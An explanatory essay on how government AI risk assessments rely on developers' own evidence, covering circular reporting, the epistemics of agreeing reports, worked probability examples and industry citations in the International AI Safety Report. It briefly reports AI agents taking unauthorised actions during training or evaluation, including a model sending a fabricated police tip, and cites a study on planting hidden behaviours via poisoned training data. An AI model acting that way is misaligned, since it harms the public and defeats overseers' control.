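# How far government AI risk assessments rest on developers' own evidence

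## What do governments publish about AI risk, and where does their evidence come from?

Government assessments of AI risk are reports and test results in which a state or an international body judges how dangerous advanced AI models are. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence to guide decisions about the technology. Since then, governments have founded testing institutes, commissioned scientific reviews and passed laws requiring companies to document their models. Some of the evidence in the assessments comes from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that train and release advanced models.

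That dependence can produce a loop. The example below is schematic and describes no particular company.

1. A developer tests its new model and concludes that the model could help a novice towards making a biological weapon. It publishes the conclusion in a system card, the document that a developer issues with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.
2. The writers of an official report on AI risk cite the system card.
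3. The developer, in a later policy paper, cites the official report as a sign that governments share its concern.
4. A reader sees a company and a government in agreement, and counts two sources.

The reader has three documents that all rest on one test. Nobody in the example lied, and the test may have been a good one. But if the report's writers neither examined the data nor ran their own test, the reader became more confident even though nobody had observed anything new. The same can happen with a reassuring claim, such as that a model's safeguards hold.

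### Four kinds of official assessment

The scope for such a loop depends on the type of document a government produces. The broadest type is the commissioned synthesis, in which experts review existing research without running tests themselves. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Governments commission the report but do not adopt its views. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and UK officials helped to run its secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it, but the writers kept full discretion over the text. Some of its findings would have been hard to obtain outside industry. For example, the report cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and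 state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

Government institutes that test AI models can produce their own evidence. The US institute did so with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. A tester can run such a model on its own machines without permission. Most of the leading American models are closed, so the institute has to reach an agreement with the developer before testing them.

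Intelligence and cyber agencies write threat assessments, which estimate what attackers will be able to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published one in May 2025 on how AI would change cyberattacks up to 2027. A shorter, more recent American assessment concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In early December 2026, the White House described a meeting between its AI task force and six technology companies, which Reuters covered in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Officials and companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies pose no immediate and widespread threat. These agencies may have secret intelligence that no company has, but in this case the discoveries being assessed came from the companies.

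Regulators also collect evidence about AI risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation. They must supply this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Developers write most of the evidence that regulators collect this way. Officials may question it closely, but the public sees little of the evidence or the questioning.

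Some official evidence falls outside these four headings and doesn't need a developer's help. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users to test four public chatbots, as Cybernews reported in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

### The British and American institutes

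The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the two government institutes that matter most here. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

The American body has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The last change followed an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Business Today, in *'AI is like fake news'*, quotes the order's definition, which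 covers exactly the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so the new term is not a claim about how intelligent the systems are. Older documents, including the assessment of GLM-5.2, still use the name CAISI.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST assigns the centre to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". On the same page, NIST makes it industry's main point of contact in the federal government and asks it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. One small office therefore examines the companies' models and also looks after some of their interests.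 This doesn't necessarily distort its test results, but it is a reason to want to see how the centre reached them.

In June 2026 Hsiao, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed an account from unnamed insiders that the administration had told the US centre for AI safety to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. On 8 November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

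The centre seems to have stopped publishing results on leading American models, which a reader would need in order to check a developer's system card against a government test. It has still published other work. It released at least one assessment of a Chinese model after the reported instruction, because that model, GLM-5.2, came out after the instruction. On 24 November it also released a draft guide for public comment, which NIST announced under the title *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools such as internet search.)

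The centre's leadership and place in government are also unsettled. A director appointed in April lost the post within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and standing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

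### Why developers hold the evidence

An outside body that wants to assess an AI model needs data, logs and the model itself, and the developer controls most of these. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers therefore largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and her co-authors favour independent evaluation, and some of them work for an organisation devoted to it, so they have a stake in the argument, but the practical facts behind the argument are hard to dispute.

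Before launch, an AI model exists only on computers that its developer owns or rents, so a government that wants to test it must get it from the developer. The US government has to ask for it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts the order with a bill introduced on 10 November that would make such reviews mandatory. For now, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through agreements with developers. In June 2026, CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements covering tests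 before and after release.

These agreements set which version of the model a tester may use, whether its safeguards are on, what internal information the tester gets, and how long the tester has. Each of these terms can change the result. For example, a tester who is given a model with its safeguards on learns how well the safeguards work but may learn little about what the model could do without them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld model details from outside evaluators and given them very short deadlines.

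After a model is released to the public, its developer can search the usage logs for people who try to write malicious software or ask about pathogens. A government sees these conversations only if the developer shares them or an investigation happens to find them.

Developers also hold the data on incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions.) The co-founder's own tally is over 80, but that is one person's count, and that person works in the security business. The delays reported in the article are more informative than the counts. By Anthropic's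 account, 72 days passed before anyone detected that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. The Australian government learned from OpenAI of a breach that had affected it 84 days earlier.

Developers also have more computing power and specialist staff than governments. They have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while CAISSI has $10 million. Few people know how to draw out a model's full abilities, and many of them work for the firms that built the models.

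Developers also choose many of the questions that their tests address. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each danger in a framework is based on a threat model, which is a stated account of who could cause harm with an AI system, or how the system itself could cause it, and by what steps. A developer will recruit novices for its tests if the threat model describes a lone amateur with no laboratory training, but it will need experts and quite different tasks if the threat model describes a state weapons programme. Officials who adopt the test results tend to adopt the developer's choice of threat model too, and that choice is easier to overlook than a numerical result.

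Government assessments would often be worse if they ignored developers' evidence, because developers know their models better than anyone. In March 2024, when the testing institutes were barely running, officials at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, wrote in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones. They also wrote that a company assessing itself benefits from its access to relevant material, but that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough because companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. I think these findings are compatible, since the company best placed to evaluate a model also has the most to lose from a bad result.

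### Dependence, common sources and circularity

Three different situations go by the name of "relying on industry", and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, a government depends on a developer for information that only the developer can supply, as the AI Office does when it reads a company's file. Officials may read the file sceptically, notice that something is missing and demand more. Dependence exposes them to errors and omissions in what the developer supplies, but it does not by itself mean that they have counted one source as two.

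When several reports rest on a common source, which can be a body of data or an assumption, their agreement counts for less than it seems to, even if none of them cites another. On 28 October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test problems produced through a partnership with CAISSI and meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Suppose that a developer and a government institute both run DualChem on the same model and get the same score. This confirms that neither made a mistake in running it, but if the problems are poor proxies for real weapons work, both results are wrong in the same direction.

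Evidence is circular when a claim leaves its source, passes through a body that does not check it independently, and returns to the source as apparent outside support. In the schematic loop, the official report depends on the developer at step 2, but the evidence becomes circular only at step 3, when the developer cites the report. If the body that wrote the report had run its own test and been free to contradict the system card, the developer could legitimately cite the report at step 3, because there would then be two tests.

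To tell these situations apart, a reader needs provenance, the record of who produced a piece of evidence, from what data, and under whose control. The cryptography statement of December 2026 shows why this matters. AI companies made the discoveries, the government judged that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, and companies then joined officials in repeating that judgement. The companies were endorsing an independent check if government cryptographers worked through the discoveries themselves, but were repeating their own account under the government's name if officials relied on the companies' description of what they had found.

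## When does a second report add evidence, and when does it only repeat the first?

If the companies had described their cryptographic discoveries wrongly, only officials who investigated the discoveries themselves could have found out. A second report therefore adds evidence if it could have come out differently had the first been false, and otherwise it only repeats the first.

By this test, second reports fall into three grades:

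- A repetition passes on the first report without new data or new scrutiny. It would have read the same whether the first was true or false.
- A partial check tests or reanalyses some of the claim and takes the rest from the developer. It could have exposed an error in the part it covered.
- An independent check rests on data, methods and judgement of its own, so it could have contradicted the first report wherever the error lay.

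Suppose a developer reports a trial in which novices planned a laboratory procedure much better with its model than with an internet search. An official review that quotes this result only repeats it. Government statisticians who reanalyse the raw scores partly check it. They can catch a calculation error, but they cannot discover that some of the novices had biology degrees, because they know the participants only from the developer's records. To catch that, the government would have to run a new trial with people it recruited itself. That trial might still use the developer's procedure, and so rely on the developer's assumption about what prevents an amateur from making a weapon. If so, it would independently check how well novices did at that procedure, but only partly check how much danger the model adds.

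So the grade applies to each claim in a report separately. The same official report can contain an independent check of a model's hacking skills and merely repeat the developer's findings on biology. Effort alone doesn't determine the grade either. A committee may spend a whole day on a system card and still only repeat it, if none of the evidence available to it would have revealed a mistake.

### Can a follower add weight?

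The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each is as accurate as the guru. A rumour is likewise no more credible from the fourth neighbour than from the first if all four passed it on uncritically.

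Goldman backed these examples with a short proof. In probability theory, the force of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nobody's mind. When one expert has already asserted a claim and a second agrees, the second expert's contribution is this ratio:

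P(second agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

A blind follower always agrees with the first expert, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1. Someone who agrees four times in five, whether or not the first expert is right, has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second report therefore adds evidence only if it was more likely to disagree with the first if the first was false than if it was true. The mere possibility of disagreement is not enough. An agency that cites a random half of the system cards it receives might have left out any one of them, but citing a card this way is no sign that the card is accurate.

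Goldman describes two ways a second expert can do better than a reflector. The second expert can reach a view without relying on the first, like another eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment, which provides an independent check. Or the second expert can start from the first one's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. This is usually a partial check, since its value depends on how many of the possible errors the objections would have found. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and fairly independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders.

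David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that counting heads is often a bad idea but argued that a dependent opinion can add weight. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese by Alves and Posselt, sets out his counterexample. A weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and sensible townspeople who know the forecaster's record believe it. They would have believed any other forecast from the same person, right or wrong, so by Goldman's argument their agreement should count for nothing. Yet their trust is a sign that the record is good, so a newcomer who learns of it has reason to believe the forecast more firmly, even though the townspeople know little about weather.

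An official report may add evidence even when it cites developers' results without rerunning them. The best argument for this is that its writers may know which companies test carefully and may leave out results they distrust. If so, readers can learn some of what the writers know from their choice of results.

How much evidence a second report adds depends on what the reader already knew. Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that an agreement counts only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it. In his example, three students who are equally good at logic take a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth and Chad give the opposite one, and a cheating neighbour has seen Chad copy from Beth. If Chad copied without thinking, the neighbour should count only one answer on each side. If Chad first considered whether Beth was reliable, and the neighbour was unsure of her reliability, Chad's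 decision to copy is some evidence for Beth's answer.

Barnett's rule also limits how much evidence Coady's townspeople can add. Their trust in the forecaster is evidence about the forecaster, but once the newcomer knows of it, their belief in any particular forecast is expected and adds nothing more. By the same reasoning, a government body that cites every system card a developer publishes has at most vouched for the developer, and a reader who already knows this learns nothing from the next citation.

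### What agreement is worth in numbers

The inputs to the calculations below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for real models, and other inputs would give other results.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability, so the prior chance (the chance before any test) that a model has it is 20%. A test flags 80% of models that have the capability and 20% of models that lack it, so the developer's test flags 160 of the 200 dangerous models and 160 of the 800 harmless ones. Half of the 320 flagged models are dangerous, so a positive result from the developer raises the chance from 20% to 50%.

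Suppose the government also reports a positive result. If it ran its own test, equally accurate but with errors unrelated to the developer's, that test would flag 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 32 of the 160 harmless ones. Of the 160 models flagged by both tests, 128 would be dangerous, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 50% to 80%. If the government merely repeated the developer's result, its report rules out none of the 320 models and the chance stays at 50%. A reader who mistakes the repetition for a separate test would therefore put the chance 30 percentage points too high.

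Often the reader cannot tell which of these happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government merely copied the developer's finding. It would then agree with a correct finding with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and with a mistaken one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the government's agreement raises the chance that the finding is correct from 50% to 60%. A partial check, such as a reanalysis that upholds nine in ten correct findings and six in ten mistaken ones, would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

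A government that only copies the developer never disagrees with it, so a negative result after the developer's positive one shows that the government ran its own test. The chance that the developer's finding is correct then falls from 50% to 20%, however strongly the reader had suspected copying. An agency's past disagreements are therefore a good guide to how much evidence its agreement adds. With tests as crude as these, a government working independently would contradict half of the developer's positive findings. More accurate tests would produce fewer disagreements, but an agency that has assessed many models without ever contradicting a developer is probably copying or using the developer's methods.

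The same approach quantifies Coady's point. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer's test is worthless and flags models by coin toss, the developer's positive result raises the chance only from 20% to 32%. If a government body runs no test but knows the field well enough to endorse 90% of sound tests and 30% of worthless ones, its endorsement raises the chance from 32% to 40% without a new observation of the model. But no endorsement of this sort can raise it above 50%, because a positive result from a test known to be sound would raise it only that far, and going higher requires another test.

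### Why five agreeing reports can be worth less than two

Another test may not help if it uses the same method as the first. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one woman who tells it by its head movements. Both methods are right nine times in ten, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions judge a chicken male and the woman judges it female, a bystander should consider the two equally likely. The millions count as one opinion because everyone who uses the strut was bound to reach the same answer.

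In Barnett's case the extra opinions are merely useless. They can do harm when the reader isn't sure that the shared method works at all. Let several testers examine the same model, and let all of them report that the capability is absent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that their common method produces this result whatever the truth, perhaps because the test questions never draw out what the model can do. Otherwise the method is sound, the testers make their errors separately, and each has the same error rates as before. After n such reports, the likelihood ratio in favour of absence is

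(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ)

The prior chance of the capability is again 20%.

| Testers who all report "absent" | Likelihood ratio for absence | Chance that the model has the capability | Chance that the method is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 11.3% | 39% |
| 2 | 2.28 | 9.9% | 45% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 10.4% | 51% |
| 5 | 1.76 | 12.4% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 16.7% | 83% |

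The second negative report slightly lowers the chance that the model has the capability, but every later one raises it. After five reports the chance is about 1 in 8, which is higher than after one. If the method were certain to be sound, five negative reports would have left a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

Each further tester who uses the same method and reports "absent" makes it more likely that the method is broken, because a sound method sometimes makes mistakes. If five testers used a sound method on a harmless model, at least one would usually raise a false alarm, so all five would report "absent" only about one time in three. With a broken method, all five would be certain to report "absent", and their reports would not be evidence either way.

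On these assumptions, four reports of "absent" and one of "present" are much stronger evidence of absence than five reports of "absent". The one dissenting report shows that the method does not always give the same answer, which raises the likelihood ratio for absence to 64.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for several cases, including police line-ups, where witnesses try to pick out the culprit from a group. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if the suspect is innocent. It also allows a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If this happens in 1% of line-ups, and the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before any witness was asked,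 no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If it happens in only one line-up in 10,000, the case is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The Talmud's explanation is that sentencing had to be postponed overnight in the hope of new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues think the rule also makes statistical sense, because in their line-up model a suspect identified by all 23 witnesses would be scarcely more likely to be guilty than innocent.

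The size of the effect depends on how likely and how severe the flaw is. If the chance of a broken method is 1% instead of 30%, the ratio for absence peaks at about 36, after four reports. That is strong reassurance, but far below the 256 that four tests with unrelated errors would give. The effect also lasts only if the flaw makes the test completely insensitive to the truth. Gunn and colleagues give another example, laboratory tests on a Roman pot, in which the flawed test remains slightly sensitive. Confidence then dips as agreeing results accumulate but eventually recovers, because even a poor test is informative if repeated often enough.

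After five negative reports, a sixth from the same method is less useful than a test of the method on a model that certainly has the capability. A broken method would give a negative result on that model too. If the method detects the capability, the reader can stop worrying that it is broken and give the five earlier reports their full weight.

### One refugee and more than a hundred reports

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when information from a single source appears to come from several. In February 2004 President George W. Bush created a commission to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, including the errors about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Its 2005 report documents such a case.

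An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Department, which circulated it to other agencies in instalments. American officers had almost no contact with him, but analysts treated the mobile laboratories as established fact, and the claim went into the official estimate of October 2002 and the American case for war. The commission found that nearly all the American information on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had invented it. US agencies eventually withdrew more than 100 reports based on his word.

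Most of the people in this chain were honest. The Germans passed on what the refugee had told them, and the Defense Department passed on what the Germans had sent. But each report only repeated the refugee's account, so an analyst who compared the latest with the earliest would have found them consistent because they came from the same man. Goldman's ratio for the hundredth report was 1, meaning that it added no evidence.

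Analysts did have other sources, but one was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Department had declared a fabricator in May 2002. The department did not withdraw his report on mobile laboratories, and within months analysts were using it again without the warning about its source.

As far as the commission's account shows, the Curveball reports shared a source, but the German service did not take the American estimate as confirmation of its own informant. An AI developer could more easily take a government assessment as confirmation of claims it had itself supplied, but those claims are also easier to trace. A system card is a named, public document, so a patient reader can follow a citation back to it. Nobody outside the agencies could have done that with Curveball.

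### What the source stands to gain

The calculations so far have treated a developer's report as a reading from an instrument with known error rates, but a developer has reasons to prefer one answer to another. Goldman includes interests and biases among the things a layperson can sensibly check, since it is often easier to find out who pays an expert than to judge the expert's argument. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to pay for trials of their more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap without any bias, but few readers would think it explains all of it.

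Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may develop a habit of overstating their evidence, especially to outsiders. If they do, a second opinion from the same field doesn't correct the bias, because the person giving it has the same habit.

An interest that makes a convenient conclusion less credible also makes an inconvenient one more credible. An unfavourable study that a drug company paid for deserves attention because the company had good reason to want a different result. Lawyers have long treated admissions against interest as more trustworthy than ordinary statements because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true.

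The same announcement can be much stronger evidence from one developer than from another, depending on their incentives. Suppose two developers each announce that a model has a dangerous capability, and the prior chance is still 20%. Alarm costs the first developer money, so it makes such an announcement for only half of the models that have the capability and 2% of those that lack it. The likelihood ratio is 25, and the chance rises to 86%. Alarm benefits the second developer, which makes the announcement for 90% of the models that have the capability and half of those that lack it. The ratio is 1.8, and the chance rises only to 31%. These inputs, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

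It is hard to say whether an AI developer goes against its own interests when it warns that a model is dangerous. If the model is its own, the warning is an admission, because a finding of danger can delay a launch, require expensive safeguards, frighten customers and invite regulation or lawsuits. A warning about a rival's model admits nothing. But even a warning about its own model may help the developer. A model that can break into a well-defended computer network is also very good at programming, so investors may read the warning as an advertisement. A warning can also support rules that suit incumbents, since large developers can afford compulsory testing and security more easily than small ones, and strict rules may hurt companies that release open-weight models most.

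To tell a developer's admission from an advertisement, it helps to consider what the developer gave up by making the claim and what the claim is about. A developer that keeps a finished model off the market because of its own findings gives up sales, while one that publishes a warning on launch day and sells the model anyway gives up very little. Great capability reflects well on a developer even when it is dangerous, but failed safeguards, a test that its own staff set up wrongly, or an incident that went unnoticed for weeks are much harder to boast about. By the same reasoning, a developer's statement that its safeguards hold is weak evidence by itself, since almost any developer would like to be able to make it.

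A developer with something to gain may still be right, and an outside test can show it. After the announcement from the developer that benefits from alarm, the chance that its claim was true stood at 31%. A positive result from an independent government test raises it to 64%, and that result is exactly as strong a piece of evidence as it would be if the developer had no stake. If an official report only repeats the announcement, the chance stays at 31%. But the claim now appears under a government's name, and a reader who doesn't check the citation cannot tell that the company behind it stood to gain.

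## How much of the International AI Safety Report rests on AI companies' work?

The *International AI Safety Report* puts an asterisk beside each reference it counts as industry work, so its citations are easier to check than those in most official documents. Readers can use the asterisks to estimate how much of the 2026 edition rests on companies' evidence. But the label has gaps, and counting asterisks doesn't show how heavily any particular finding depends on a company.

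### Who could change the text

The International AI Safety Report lists 34 writers, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the project. Most work at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and none lists an AI developer as an employer, but some have done research with developers. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto co-wrote four of the papers marked with an asterisk, and Bengio co-wrote another.

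Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the international advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decided which comments to adopt. A reviewer at OpenAI could point out a mistake about GPT-5, supply a source or argue that a passage was unfair, but could not strike out a finding. The published report names the reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell what changes the companies requested or how often the writers agreed.

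The list of industry reviewers has 18 entries, including the large developers, the consultancy Deloitte and several small firms. The Safety Report lists about 30 organisations as civil society reviewers, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Dozens of individuals also commented informally. The report doesn't give their employers, but some, such as Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, work for developers.

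The panel had members from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, who gave only technical feedback. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no government nominee on the panel, although American companies commented on the draft. Nine staff from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, ran the secretariat.

People who doubt some of the claims about AI risk also took part. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, belonged to the writing group, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, were also senior advisers. People who disagree this much are unlikely to accept a company's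 interpretation of its results without debating it. But they had no more access to the underlying data than other readers of a system card, so they could not have found out whether a developer had scored a test correctly.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, introduces the Safety Report as the work of independent experts. That fairly describes the writers, but they can still depend on companies for their evidence.

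### Counting the asterisks

The International AI Safety Report marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Bengio and colleagues call these works "industry-affiliated references".

The figures below are this reference work's own hand count of the first 559 references in the International AI Safety Report. The total is 1,451, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute. The Safety Report numbers its references in order of first appearance, so these 559 cover the background chapter and most of the material on malicious use. The share of company work may differ in the later parts, and could well be higher in the chapter on risk management, which describes the companies' own safety frameworks.

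The last two rows of the table count each distinct work cited in a section once, including works the Safety Report had already cited. For the few works numbered above 559, the asterisk comes from the text, where it appears beside the number.

| References | Number | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39, cited as examples of AI systems | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| 40 to 559 | 520 | 114 | 22% |
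| All of 1 to 559 | 559 | 145 | 26% |
| Cited in the section on cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Cited in the section on biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |

Of the first 100 references, 45 have asterisks, but that count overstates how much of the evidence comes from companies. The background chapter opens with a list of AI systems, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, and cites the developer's own document for most of them. These citations show only that the products exist. Without the first 39 references, the share with asterisks falls to about one in five.

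The share is highest in the section on cyberattacks, but not all of the companies there develop AI models. Five large AI companies published 19 of the 32 works with an asterisk: Anthropic (seven), OpenAI (four), Google (four), Microsoft (three) and Amazon (one). Another seven come from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Check Point. The remaining six are research papers.

In the section on biological and chemical risks, ten of the 18 works are documents in which developers describe their own models or rules. Eight are system cards, which Google calls model cards, and two are announcements about safety frameworks.

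### Where the label goes wrong

The DeepSeek-R1 paper, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes one of its models, appears twice in the reference list. Only the version that DeepSeek released itself has an asterisk, although the version that the journal *Nature* published later has largely the same authors.

This is part of a pattern. None of the 145 references with an asterisk is a journal article or a conference paper. All of them are preprints, which authors post online before peer review, or documents that companies and other organisations put out themselves. Yet researchers at AI companies often publish in journals and at conferences, and the list contains well-known examples without an asterisk:

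- Google DeepMind's two papers on AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins
- the OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback
- Google's papers on chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting a model to reason in steps, and on PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots
- an Anthropic paper on which abilities of large models are predictable

All of these should probably count as industry work under the stated definition. The label was apparently never applied to journal or conference papers, so the true share of industry work is higher than 26%. A precise figure would require checking every author's affiliation.

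Most of these missing asterisks are in the background chapter and make little difference to the findings on risk. In the section on biological and chemical risks, only one of the AlphaFold papers is missing an asterisk. That section also cites two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI industry consortium. These publications have no asterisk because the consortium is not a for-profit company. Counting all three works would raise the section's share from 22% to 26%.

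Some works also have an asterisk by mistake. A survey of how worried British people are about deepfakes has one, although its authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The label also covers the consultancy McKinsey, which doesn't develop leading AI models. To measure how much evidence comes from developers, a reader would have to leave such works out.

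Even a perfect label would show only who wrote a work, not who supplied the data, the model or the computing power. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how few corrupted documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model during training. Anthropic carried out the study jointly with UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, but the paper has no asterisk, so a reader who relied on the label would miss this collaboration between a developer and a government institute.

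A work marked with an asterisk does not necessarily support the developers. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, reported that GPT-5 was about twice as good at hacking when XBOW's own software directed it. Bengio and colleagues cite this as a sign that tests before release can miss some of a model's abilities. XBOW had a product to promote, but its result cast doubt on OpenAI's testing, and the asterisk puts it in the same category as OpenAI's system card.

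### Where the finding on biological weapons comes from

One of the Safety Report's most prominent findings is that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The finding appears in the list of key developments, the executive summary and the section on biological and chemical risks. Only that section gives citations for it, to five documents, all marked with an asterisk: two system cards from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and a model card from Google.

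The summary phrase "could not rule out" obscures differences between the companies' findings. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 had reached the level its framework calls "High capability", but it treated them as if they had. Anthropic likewise found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold, and said that further testing might find some. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. An alert is a positive result of a kind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic described inconclusive tests.

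The five documents are good evidence of what the companies did. Each developer knows which safeguards it switched on, and nobody is better placed to report its test results. The companies also probably took the danger seriously, since they accepted that filters blocking dangerous questions would sometimes block legitimate scientists too.

Developers' statements that they cannot rule out a danger are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. A crude test can rule out very little, so a developer that uses one will report that it cannot rule out the danger whether or not the danger is real. On its own, such a statement should hardly change a reader's estimate of the risk.

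Bengio and colleagues did not rerun the tests, so they repeat what the companies reported about the models' abilities. But they state that the judgement was the companies' own, and they don't present it as proof that novices can now make weapons. They write that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall risk, and they cite experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory procedures are still obstacles for novices.

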